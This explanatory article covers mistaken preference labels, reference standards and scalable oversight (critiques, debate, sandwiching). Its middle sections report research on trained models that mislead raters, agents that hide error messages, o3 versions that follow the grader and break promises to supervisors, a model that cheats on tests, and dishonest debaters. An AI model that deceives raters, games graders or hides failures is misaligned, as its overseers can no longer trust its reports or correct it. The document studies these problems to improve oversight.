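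However, the developer only needs to be sure that one rater does better than chance. If they know this about a pharmacist on questions about doses, for example, and the raters' mistakes are independent, they can tell which solution is right for all the raters.

### Planting errors

Developers can also test whether raters beat chance by making pairs with a known answer. Suppose a pharmacist confirms that a reply about methotrexate is correct. The developer changes "once a week" to "once a day" in a copy and asks lay raters to compare the two. If the developer also writes a warmer version of each, raters can choose between a correct plain reply and a dangerous warm one, and between a correct warm reply and a dangerous plain one. By comparing the results, the developer can estimate both terms in the two-term model: the rater's ability to detect quality and the influence of surface features.

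Crowdsourcing projects commonly mix in items with known answers to find careless raters, and the same check can test a reference standard. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), two people judged whether entries from different sources referred to the same thing, and the researchers already knew the answers. The people's average score was right for every true match but for only 82.7 percent of the non-matches, giving an overall accuracy of 91.3 percent. All the errors were therefore false matches, and a model grader that also reported too many matches would agree with the two people more often than its accuracy justified.

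Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A model that wrongly treats methotrexate as a daily drug will write a consistent reply, perhaps advising the patient to take it with breakfast, while a correct reply edited to say "daily" may still mention "your weekly dose" elsewhere. Also, the developer can plant only the kinds of error that someone has thought of.

### Expert panels and fixed rules

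For natural outputs, the obvious standard is a panel of experts. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used one. Among the studies that gave the panel's size, most used only two or three members, which seems small for diagnoses hard enough to need a panel. Eighty-three percent of the studies left out key details about who was on the panel, what they saw or how they decided.

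A panel can also make the test it is judging look more accurate than it is. Experts who see the test's result may give it too much weight and agree with it, which researchers call incorporation bias. Hiding the result avoids this but may remove information the experts need. Two of the studies had the panel decide once without the result and again with it.

Developers already use panels of specialists and could easily copy this two-stage version. Pharmacists would check both answers against reference works and record a verdict. They would then see the model grader's verdict and reasons and decide whether to change theirs. Hwang and colleagues tried something close to the second stage by showing annotators the model judge's opinion of disputed passages. A developer who reported only the final verdicts couldn't tell how much of the agreement between the pharmacists and the grader came from persuasion.

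Researchers can also replace the discussion with a fixed rule for combining several imperfect tests, known as a composite reference standard. The rule is transparent and treats every case alike, but it always favors one kind of mistake. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and two checkers with independent errors each catch 80 percent of the dangerous answers and wrongly flag 5 percent of the safe ones. If one flag is enough, the rule catches 48 dangerous answers but also wrongly flags about 93 safe ones. If both checkers must flag an answer, the rule wrongly flags only two or three safe answers but misses 18 dangerous ones.

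*Tiny Moves* (2026) uses the stricter rule to evaluate a model grader, counting an error only when two human experts flag it independently. A real error that the grader finds but one expert misses therefore counts as a false alarm. For preference labels, a developer could label an answer as better only if it passes a dose check, contains no false citations and wins a specialist's vote, and leave the pair unlabelled if neither answer does all three. That would exclude many of the hardest pairs.

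### Rechecking only the disagreements

A cheaper approach is to accept every label on which people and the grader agree and ask a specialist to settle the rest. Medical researchers call this discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that experts generally advise against it because the results are biased. Suppose people and a grader are each right on 80 percent of pairs, and both are wrong on 15 percent. They disagree on 10 percent of pairs, and the specialist, who is never wrong, sides with each of them half the time. The grader now matches 95 percent of the corrected labels, although it is right on only 80 percent of pairs, because the specialist never reviewed the 15 percent where both were wrong.

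*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) validated a model grader on 138 coding responses. Researchers labelled the responses without seeing the grader's output, then re-examined every disagreement. The paper reports 94 percent agreement between the grader and the resulting labels. This figure is probably too high, but perhaps not by much, because anyone can look up whether a software package or function exists. The same procedure would be much riskier for treatment plans, which are harder to check.

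The remedy is to send the specialist a random sample of the agreements as well. In the example, people and the grader agree on 900 of 1,000 pairs, and a specialist who checked 90 of those would find about 15 shared mistakes. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 150, the true number. The specialist still has to be right, and shouldn't know which pairs were disagreements.

### Waiting for the outcome

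Later events can also show who was right. About a quarter of the panel studies in the review by Bertens and colleagues gave the experts information collected after the original examination, which can make a diagnosis more credible. But some patients drop out, and doctors order different tests for different patients, usually for a reason. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) explains that when researchers mostly check patients who tested positive, the test appears to catch more cases and raise more false alarms than it really does.

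The same would happen to a developer who mainly followed up flagged answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 medical answers are harmful, and a grader flags 80 of them along with 90 safe ones. The developer traces what happened after every flagged answer but after only a tenth of the others, which adds 2 harmful answers and 81 safe ones. Among the traced answers, the grader caught 80 of 82 harmful ones (98 percent) and passed 81 of 171 safe ones (47 percent). Its true rates are 80 and 90 percent. If the developer picked the tenth at random, counting each traced unflagged answer ten times corrects both figures. User complaints can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows how likely each harmed user was to complain.

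For preference labels, a developer could store raters' choices between two forecasts, or two proposed repairs to a program, and score them against the outcomes months later. Published examples seem to be scarce, although the method isn't technically difficult. It would work best where the outcome shows how good both answers were. An election result does this for two forecasts of that election, but a patient can follow only one of two treatment plans, so the result can't show how well the other would have worked.

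## What training does with mistaken labels

Developers usually train on preference labels long before any outcome could show which labels were right. How mistaken labels affect the language model depends largely on whether the mistakes are random or systematic.

### Random flips and shared mistakes

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer B to answer A, which gives a fitted reward gap of 1.39. If a software fault then reverses a fifth of the labels at random, B wins 68 percent of the time and the gap falls to 0.75. B's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, so the developer needs roughly three times as many labels to be equally sure that raters prefer B. As long as fewer than half the labels flip at random, the answer most raters prefer still wins more often, and more labels make up for the weaker signal.

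Most raters chose the daily dose in the methotrexate pair, so more labels make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

Researchers have long had ways to deal with randomly flipped labels, such as filtering out suspicious ones. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, point out that these methods may not work well on complex tasks, where errors tend to come from faulty reasoning or social biases and are therefore systematic.

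### Picking the best of 16

One simple way to use a reward model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose a model writes 16 answers that vary independently in quality, q, and polish, s, each following a standard normal distribution. The reward model has learned its raters' weights from the two-term model exactly, so it scores each answer as a·q + g·s. The highest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and this gain divides between quality and polish according to their weights:

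quality gain = 1.77 · a / √(a² + g²)

polish gain = 1.77 · g / √(a² + g²)

The middle row of the table adds random error with a standard deviation of 1 to every score, as might happen if the developer had too few labels.

| Reward model | Rise in quality | Rise in polish |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, g = 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| a = 1, g = 0.5, with random error | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| a = 0.2, g = 0.5 | 0.66 | 1.64 |

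Collecting more labels would reduce the random error and bring the second row closer to the first. It wouldn't change the third row, because the reward model there already reproduces its raters' judgments perfectly. The developer also couldn't detect the problem from the scores, because the chosen answer scores 1.77 standard deviations above average in all three rows.

With 1,000 answers to choose from instead of 16, quality in the third row would rise by 1.20 and polish by 3.01. Quality still improves because this example has no trade-off between the two. Real answers often do, for example when a reply has room for either a warning or some reassurance. If quality and polish have a correlation of −0.6, the third reward model's choice from 16 answers is 0.43 standard deviations below average in quality and 1.63 above average in polish.

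### An experiment with human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, the researchers had dismissed recruits who did badly in a training round, and they paid raters more for correct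 judgments.

The language models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. For the reading task, the researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model built from votes on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters tested programs. In a pilot, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. Raters' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, 0.49 with true correctness, and 0.63 with each other.

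Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Correctness barely changed, but approval rose in all three set-ups:

| | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
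| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the first row, raters ended up doing worse than chance. Raters seemed to try at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's answers and wrote slightly more tests.

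Raters' comments suggest that the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence before training, and were more consistent afterwards. Raters found the trained model's arguments convincing when they contained invented statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that raters wrote. In one case, the original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests, and its clear structure let the rater find the error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the rater wrote.

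In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the rate at which raters approved wrong answers rose much less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work but found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The reward models received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but not the story, so they could assess whether the argument sounded plausible but could not check it. The language model received only the beginning of each story. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened versions and rated 86 to 88 percent of examples as no longer containing enough information to answer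 the question.

In the terms of the best-of-16 example, *a* was close to zero for the reward model and the language model could do little to raise *q*, so there was little left to improve except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the language model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When they used the newer model without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They count this result as an absence of reward hacking, because accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. But flat accuracy is compatible with the original finding that approval rose while correctness hardly changed.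 Only new human ratings could settle whether the repaired model misleads people, and they did not collect any. They also reran only one of the three set-ups.

Jiaxin Wen, the original paper's first author, replied that withholding the story was deliberate, because people with little time can't check a long text and judges in earlier experiments hadn't seen the whole story either. Wen and colleagues added that shortening texts is common in reinforcement learning and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. Chandna and colleagues answered that the earlier judges had other information to rely on, and that the original paper never mentioned these choices. An appendix does list the reward models' inputs without the story, but a reader could easily take this as shorthand, because the same table also leaves the story out of the language model's input.

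The reply is partly convincing. At a normal reading speed, a rater would need about 15 minutes for a passage of this length, so a rater with three minutes misses most of it. But the raters could still look up a quotation or search for a name, and the reward model could not. The reply also doesn't justify training a model to answer questions about text it hasn't seen, which a developer would fix if they noticed it.

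The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not rerun this experiment, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain with these problems fixed. The reward was realistic in the relevant respect, because it was based only on simple cases and the raters also tended to try only simple cases.

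Raters approved more wrong answers after training in all three set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues agree that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. But the reading results show what happens when the reward model cannot detect quality at all, and they provide little evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect or how large it would be.

### What raters do not see

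A rater who judges an AI agent often sees only its final report or a log, not the web pages it read or the commands it ran. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyzed mathematically what RLHF does in this case. In their model, the rater sees part of each run, forms a belief about the rest, and estimates the run's expected value under that belief. The probability that the rater prefers one run to another then follows the Bradley–Terry model, applied to those estimates. As a result, training favors whatever looks best given what the rater can see.

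Suppose an agent has to install a program, and the installation fails half the time. A success is worth 6, and a failure with a visible error message is worth 0. If the agent hides the message, a failure is worth −2, because the user doesn't know that anything went wrong. The log is then empty, as it would be if the agent had never tried. The rater values never trying at 1. A trusting rater who sees an empty log and thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure values the log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7.

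| Agent's behavior | Apparent value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Shows error messages | 3.00 | 3 |
| Hides error messages | 3.35 | 2 |

Training on this rater's labels teaches the agent to hide its errors. If the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than one in three, an empty log would look worse to the rater than an error message, and the agent would learn to show its errors.

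Overly suspicious raters cause a different problem. Suppose a successful installation normally prints no message, and the rater assumes from the silence that the agent skipped the task. The agent may then learn to print a long log that nobody wants, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

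Their main theorem says that these are the only two ways to go wrong. Let J be the average true value of an agent's behavior and J_obs its average apparent value. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates what happened and E⁻ the average amount by which the rater underestimates it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

When the behavior that training selects does not maximize J, and the truly best behavior does not maximize J_obs, the selected behavior has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must therefore be higher. Either the rater overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the behavior reduces underestimation at the expense of true value, which they call overjustification, or both. Neither requires the agent to intend anything.

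The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, training that finds the behavior with the highest apparent value, and a rater whose view is fully determined by what happened. It does not show how large the loss will be. If raters knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, their mistakes would average out and the apparent value would match the true value. But they would need to know how often the agent hides errors, which is usually part of what the developer is trying to find out.

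Raters can also be wrong about what the system is able to do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two partial routes for a self-driving car, a short one along a cliff and a longer one inland. A rater who expects perfect driving will prefer the cliff road, and a car trained on that preference may later drive off the cliff. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about the system's abilities changed their preferences. The paper also proves that, in a simple setting, if the rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each future step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.9, this limit is ten times the misjudgment.

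### Models that follow the grader

In these examples, training reinforces particular habits that raters happen to reward, such as hiding error messages. A model might also learn more generally to work out what its grader rewards and do that. The two kinds of model could behave the same way in training but differently afterwards. If graders began to prefer short answers, a model that had only learned to write long ones would keep writing them, while a model that followed its grader would change as soon as it found out.

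Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this more general tendency in OpenAI's o3. They took four versions from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. To change a version's beliefs, they trained copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewards one style of code and an OpenAI leadership that prefers another. The second copy's documents swapped the two styles. If both copies follow the grader, they will write code in opposite styles.

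On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly. This trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on some of the other tests. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less between versions.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, but it needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

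| | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it read any documents. Reading that the grader rewards honesty made it mostly honest, but reading that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty had little effect when the grader seemed to reward dishonesty. A test in which the model could falsify regulatory reports showed a similar pattern.

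This evidence comes from one training run, and the tasks were mostly short. Training on invented documents may also have changed the model in ways the researchers didn't measure. As a check, they applied the method to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained in a setting where it learned to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average difference between copies in the grader's favor was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training.

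The grader in these experiments was automated, so the results are only indirect evidence about preference labels. If a model learned to follow human raters in the same way, the raters' blind spots would affect its behavior even where training had never rewarded an error. The model might give careful citations when it believed a rater would check them and invent citations when it believed the rater would not.

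### When the examples are unreliable too

On hard tasks, people may also write bad sample answers for the model to imitate before RLHF. Ye and colleagues studied what happens when both the sample answers and the comparisons are unreliable. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the fallible human, writing solutions and choosing between answers to train a larger model. The tasks were school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely.

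The larger models became more accurate than the small ones they imitated, though less accurate than when they learned from correct solutions. The next step was to train on the small model's comparisons using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model to fit the labels without a separate reward model. This step added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse.

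With perfectly accurate comparisons, DPO did improve the models, so the labels were at least part of the problem. To explain why DPO failed with inaccurate comparisons, Ye and colleagues point to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is weak, the model fits the mistakes in the comparisons, but if it is strong, the model can't move far enough to unlearn the mistakes it picked up from the sample answers.

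They propose using the comparisons to repair the sample answers instead:

1. Split the sample answers into two halves and train a model on each.
2. Have each model write new answers to the questions in the half it did not see.
3. Ask the rater to compare each new answer with the original, and replace the original if the rater prefers the new one. Replace at most 15 percent of the answers in a round.
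4. Train a fresh model on the repaired answers, and repeat.

This method did better than DPO in all four settings with simulated supervision and also with real people, who had one to two minutes to write each sample answer and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. But comparing answers to everyday instructions seems to have been fairly easy even at that speed. The human results most resembled the simulations with poor sample answers and accurate comparisons, so they are weak evidence about raters who lack the knowledge to compare answers.

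The method still relies on raters being right often enough. Suppose that on each of 100 questions, exactly one of the two answers, original or new, is correct, and that the original is correct on 40. If raters pick the correct answer 70 percent of the time and the developer always follows their choice, the number of correct answers rises from 40 to 70. If raters are right only 20 percent of the time, as on the methotrexate pair, it falls to 20.

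### Modelling the rater's mistakes

If a developer knows how raters go wrong, it seems possible to correct for it. In the third row of the best-of-16 table, a developer who knew that g was 0.5 and could measure polish would subtract 0.5·s from every score. The choice would then depend only on quality, and quality would rise by 1.77 instead of 0.66. An imperfect correction would also help, since subtracting only 0.3·s would raise quality by 1.25.

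*When Your AIs Deceive You* includes a small test of this idea. Lang and colleagues simulated raters with a partial view and gave the learning algorithm those raters' exact beliefs. This version found the best behavior in three of the four cases where ordinary RLHF failed to find it. In one of the three, the labels did not contain enough information to identify the best behavior, and the researchers attributed the success to luck.

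The fourth case failed because different values can produce identical labels. Suppose a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The rater's choices then depend only on the average value of the two kinds of success, so a learner could rate one kind far too high and the other far too low and still predict every label. More comparisons would not correct this, even if the learner knew the rater's beliefs perfectly. When the labels do determine the values, Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in modelling the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

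A developer can't realistically write down everything a rater believes about a long sequence of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes describing those beliefs with a limited set of features. In an early experiment, raters approved of a simulated robot hand that seemed to be grasping a ball but was only in front of it. If the developer knows the raters believed the hand had grasped the ball, the developer can treat their approval as good evidence that they value grasping and reward real grasps from then on.

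This approach also covers raters who see everything but misunderstand it, like the lay raters who read "once a day" and thought it was safe. Suppose raters care about safe dosing and warmth, and believe every reply they see is safe. The developer can then learn from their labels how much they value warmth, but not how much they value safety. If the developer adds a reply that tells the patient to swallow the whole bottle, raters will recognise the danger, and their choices will show how much safety matters to them. In Lang and Forré's terms, the belief model becomes complete when raters' beliefs about the examples cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

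But the developer can know that raters value safety and still not know which methotrexate answer is safe. Lang and Forré's theory assumes that someone can describe both what raters believe about an answer and what is true of it. They suggest that the internal representations of large language models might supply such descriptions, but they have not tested this.

Giving less weight to unreliable raters has a similar limit. The adjustment in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* can shift influence toward judgments that are more likely to reflect what raters really want, but if every rater misses the same flaw, there are no better judgments to shift it to. In the best-of-16 example, this is the case where *a* is zero. Subtracting the effect of polish would then give every answer the same score, and the developer would be choosing at random. That would still be an improvement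 on the methotrexate pair, since a random choice is right half the time and the lay raters were right a fifth of the time. To do better, the developer would need a rater, tool or reference work that can identify the weekly dose as correct.

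## Helping people judge hard outputs

A lay rater who knows almost no pharmacology could still judge the methotrexate pair correctly if someone pointed to the words "once a day" and opened a drug reference at the right page, because the rater would only have to notice that the two texts disagree. Scalable oversight is the effort to give people this kind of help, usually from other AI models, so that they can supervise AI systems on tasks they can't judge unaided. In the two-term model, good help raises *a*, the rater's ability to detect quality, while bad help leaves *a* unchanged and adds something else that can sway the rater.

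### Four kinds of help

The simplest kind of help is a critique. A second model lists possible flaws in the answer, and the rater decides whether each one is real and how much it matters. This works when a flaw is much easier to confirm than to find. If the critique misses a flaw, the rater may be falsely reassured, and if it includes many doubtful points, the rater has to sort them. On its developers' own benchmark, CMU Paper Reviewer, a Carnegie Mellon system that criticises scientific papers, averages 4.7 points per paper with a precision of 95.5 percent, which is four or five sound points and almost no unsound ones. A rival, OpenAIReview, averages 18.6 points with a precision of 57.6 percent, or roughly 11 sound points and 8 unsound ones. A specialist might prefer the longer list and discard the bad points, but a lay rater couldn't tell which points were bad.

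In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how two models argue for different answers, a person decides which argued better, and training rewards the models accordingly. The judge doesn't have to follow the whole argument. Suppose one model claims a million-step proof is valid and its opponent claims it contains a mistake. The opponent says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after 20 rounds they are arguing about a single step that the judge can check. But this works only if the opponent can find the mistake. If it can determine only that the conclusion is false, it must guess a half each time, and its chance of ending on the bad step is about one in a million.

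Splitting a task means breaking a long answer into claims, having the rater judge each one, and combining the verdicts by a rule. An answer can be bad even if each claim in it is fine. For example, a reply might state that patients take methotrexate weekly and that trimethoprim treats urinary infections. Both statements are true, but taking the two drugs together can be fatal, and a rater who checks one claim at a time may miss this. Small error rates also matter when a reply contains many claims. If a rater judges 95 percent of claims correctly and makes mistakes independently, they will judge all 20 claims in a reply correctly only 36 percent of the time.

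The person who writes a rubric decides in advance what raters will check. A pharmacist who writes "the reply gives a weekly dose" has already done the hard part of the judgment, and the lay rater only has to read the reply and mark the item as met or not met. If the pharmacist writes "the dosing is appropriate" instead, the rater has to judge the dosing. Anything the pharmacist leaves out goes unchecked. Rubrics can also help specialists. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three economists or social scientists used one rubric to score 280 runs of an AI-assisted research system, without knowing which version of the system had produced each run. Their mean kappa was 0.67, but nobody scored the runs without the rubric, so it's unclear how much of that agreement was due to the rubric.

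### Sandwiching

To test whether help works, researchers need tasks where they can check the rater's final judgment. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a design now called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who know less than the model, use the help to judge its answers. Experts, who know more than the model, take part only at the end, when they score the non-experts' judgments.

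A sandwiching experiment should report the accuracy of the unaided people, the aided people and the model alone. Suppose lay raters choose the better of two medical replies, and pharmacists supply the correct answers. The raters are right 60 percent of the time on their own and 78 percent of the time with a model's critiques, so the critiques helped. But if the model is right 85 percent of the time by itself, the developer would get more accurate labels by using the model without the raters.

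The design depends on the experts being right. If the pharmacists also wrongly believed in a daily dose, the experiment would count critiques as successful when they led raters to choose it. Developers face the same problem when they validate graders against imperfect labels. Because sandwiching needs correct expert answers, it can only test help on questions that some expert can answer, whereas developers most want help with questions that no expert can. They have to assume that help that worked on the questions experts can answer will also work on the ones they can't.

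Researchers can also create an expertise gap by hiding information. Someone who has read a story is an expert on it compared with someone who hasn't, and anyone can check an answer by opening the book. This makes experiments cheap, but the judge lacks only access to the text and can understand a quotation from it immediately. A judge who has never studied chemistry, however, may get nothing from a quotation about reaction mechanisms.

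### Early experiments on code and reading

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a language model trained to write critiques of computer code. Contractors had inserted bugs into some of the code, so the researchers knew where those bugs were. A second reviewer preferred critiques written with CriticGPT's help to those written by unaided people about 60 percent of the time, though this figure itself comes from preference labels. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent bugs than it did alone, but they did not catch more real ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Human-AI Complementarity* that the critic outperformed individual people but did not help the combined team outperform the critic.

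Some of the first debate experiments used people in place of models. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had pairs of people argue about the answers to physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalls that Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and fixed each one until she reached one she couldn't fix. The dishonest debater would build a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that the argument looked suspicious. The dishonest one could reply that a real flaw ought to be easy to point out, and the judge had no good answer to that. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

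Debate did better on reading tasks. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, describes an experiment with competitive debaters from New York University. The debaters had read a story, and a judge who had not read it chose between two answers to a question about it. Other judges took advice from a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. In the published paper, from 2023, Michael and colleagues report that judges were right 84 percent of the time with debate and 74 percent with a consultant. Judges in the debates also had a better sense of how likely they were to be right. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without the story or any help. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them, for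 example by having them write several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate, which is encouraging because the added persuasiveness could have helped both sides equally.

These judges started with almost no information, and the debaters could quote the text to them. Jain and colleagues interpret the earlier studies as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge does not. If so, debate could help in many real cases, such as when a rater has ten minutes for a 300-page report, but not when a rater has read a whole proof and can't follow it.

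### Fact-checking with and without the AI's verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested several kinds of help for raters recruited online, who judged whether single sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate. Developers already pay people to do this task. Other raters, whose work the researchers considered high quality, had provided reference labels for 1,918 sentences.

The researchers also trained an AI model to do the task. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, reasons about them and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that gave this verdict as the model's confidence, which predicted accuracy fairly well.

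The AI model was better than people overall, but not on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower:

| Who judged | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain ones |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of unaided people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI model, with unaided people judging the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The researchers then tested ten versions of assistance, which showed raters different parts of the AI model's work. When raters saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only the search results and quotations, they did better where the model was right and no worse where it was wrong. Letting people with this evidence judge the uncertain sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. If the division of labour stayed the same, these people were right about roughly 85 percent of the 280 sentences. Some of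 the rise may reflect practice, since successive rounds drew on the same pool of raters.

An extra term in the two-term model shows why a verdict can do harm where evidence helps:

P(A preferred) = σ(a·Δq + g·Δs + h·v)

Here v is 1 if the AI model favors A and −1 if it favors B, and h is the pull of its opinion on the rater. Take a rater with a = 1.4 and g = 0.5, and suppose the better answer is the less polished one. Alone, this rater is right 71 percent of the time. Now show the rater the AI's verdict, with h = 2, or evidence that raises *a* to 2:

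| Help | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 88% | 67% |
| Evidence only | 82% | 82% |

The numbers are invented, but they fit the trial, which also found that the most useful help on the full set of sentences was not the most useful on the uncertain ones. A verdict from a reliable adviser is good help, but the developer sends people the cases on which the adviser is unreliable, so a verdict is the wrong kind of help to give them.

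As raters gained practice, even the search results stopped helping them, and the versions of the assistance that included verdicts made them less accurate. A developer who had tested the assistance only once, on new raters, would have kept using it after it became useless or harmful.

The trial's reference labels may also share the raters' errors, a common problem with reference standards. The people who supplied the labels did much the same job as the raters, only more carefully, and may have trusted the same unreliable websites. The task also suits this kind of help, because raters can check a sentence about a date or a dose with one good source and need no training to understand it.

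Help can make raters agree without making them more accurate. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a machine learning paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's own reviewers, working separately, gave it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored the four readers to one opinion, as a model judge's reasons seem to have done for some of the near-experts in the study by Hwang and colleagues. With only four people and one paper, the pattern could also be due to chance. If anchoring is the cause, the readers' ratings would look far more reliable than the reviewers' but would reflect little more than the critique's opinion.

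Asking people for their own decision before they see the AI's is a partial remedy. Jain and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces over-reliance. They also cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and others, which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two working alone. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that adding a person or an AI improves the process.

### Combined labelling in Skywork-Reward-V2

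Developers can also use help of this kind to produce training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used people and language models together to decide which labels to trust. The first stage covered about a million pairs and repeated this cycle eight times:

1. A language model writes notes on each pair, including the kind of task, what a good answer needs, and a guideline for choosing between these two answers.
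2. People label a small set of pairs using the notes, which they can correct. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code. They may ask AI models for advice but must make the final decision themselves.
3. The researchers train a reward model on labels from language models, test it on the people's labels, and collect new pairs that resemble its mistakes.
4. Language models label the new pairs, with similar pairs that people have labelled as examples.

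The second stage involved no people. The researchers kept the existing label wherever the reward model agreed with it and had language models judge many of the remaining pairs again. They ended up with 26 million pairs.

To see what the help contributed, they had the same people label three comparable sets of pairs with different amounts of it. They then measured the average score of the resulting reward models on a group of benchmarks:

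| What the people had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No newly labelled pairs | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the notes and guidelines | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI models and the full instructions | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the benefit of the notes alone is uncertain. The benefit of the full procedure is too large to be explained by those earlier differences. But the last row adds several things at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the search engine from that of the AI advice. If much of the gain came from the advice, the "human" labels were partly model labels.

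Labels from people still mattered. In another comparison, filtering the pairs with language models alone improved the score by only 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. The researchers suggest their language models may have been poor judges. Much better models now exist, so the gap may have narrowed.

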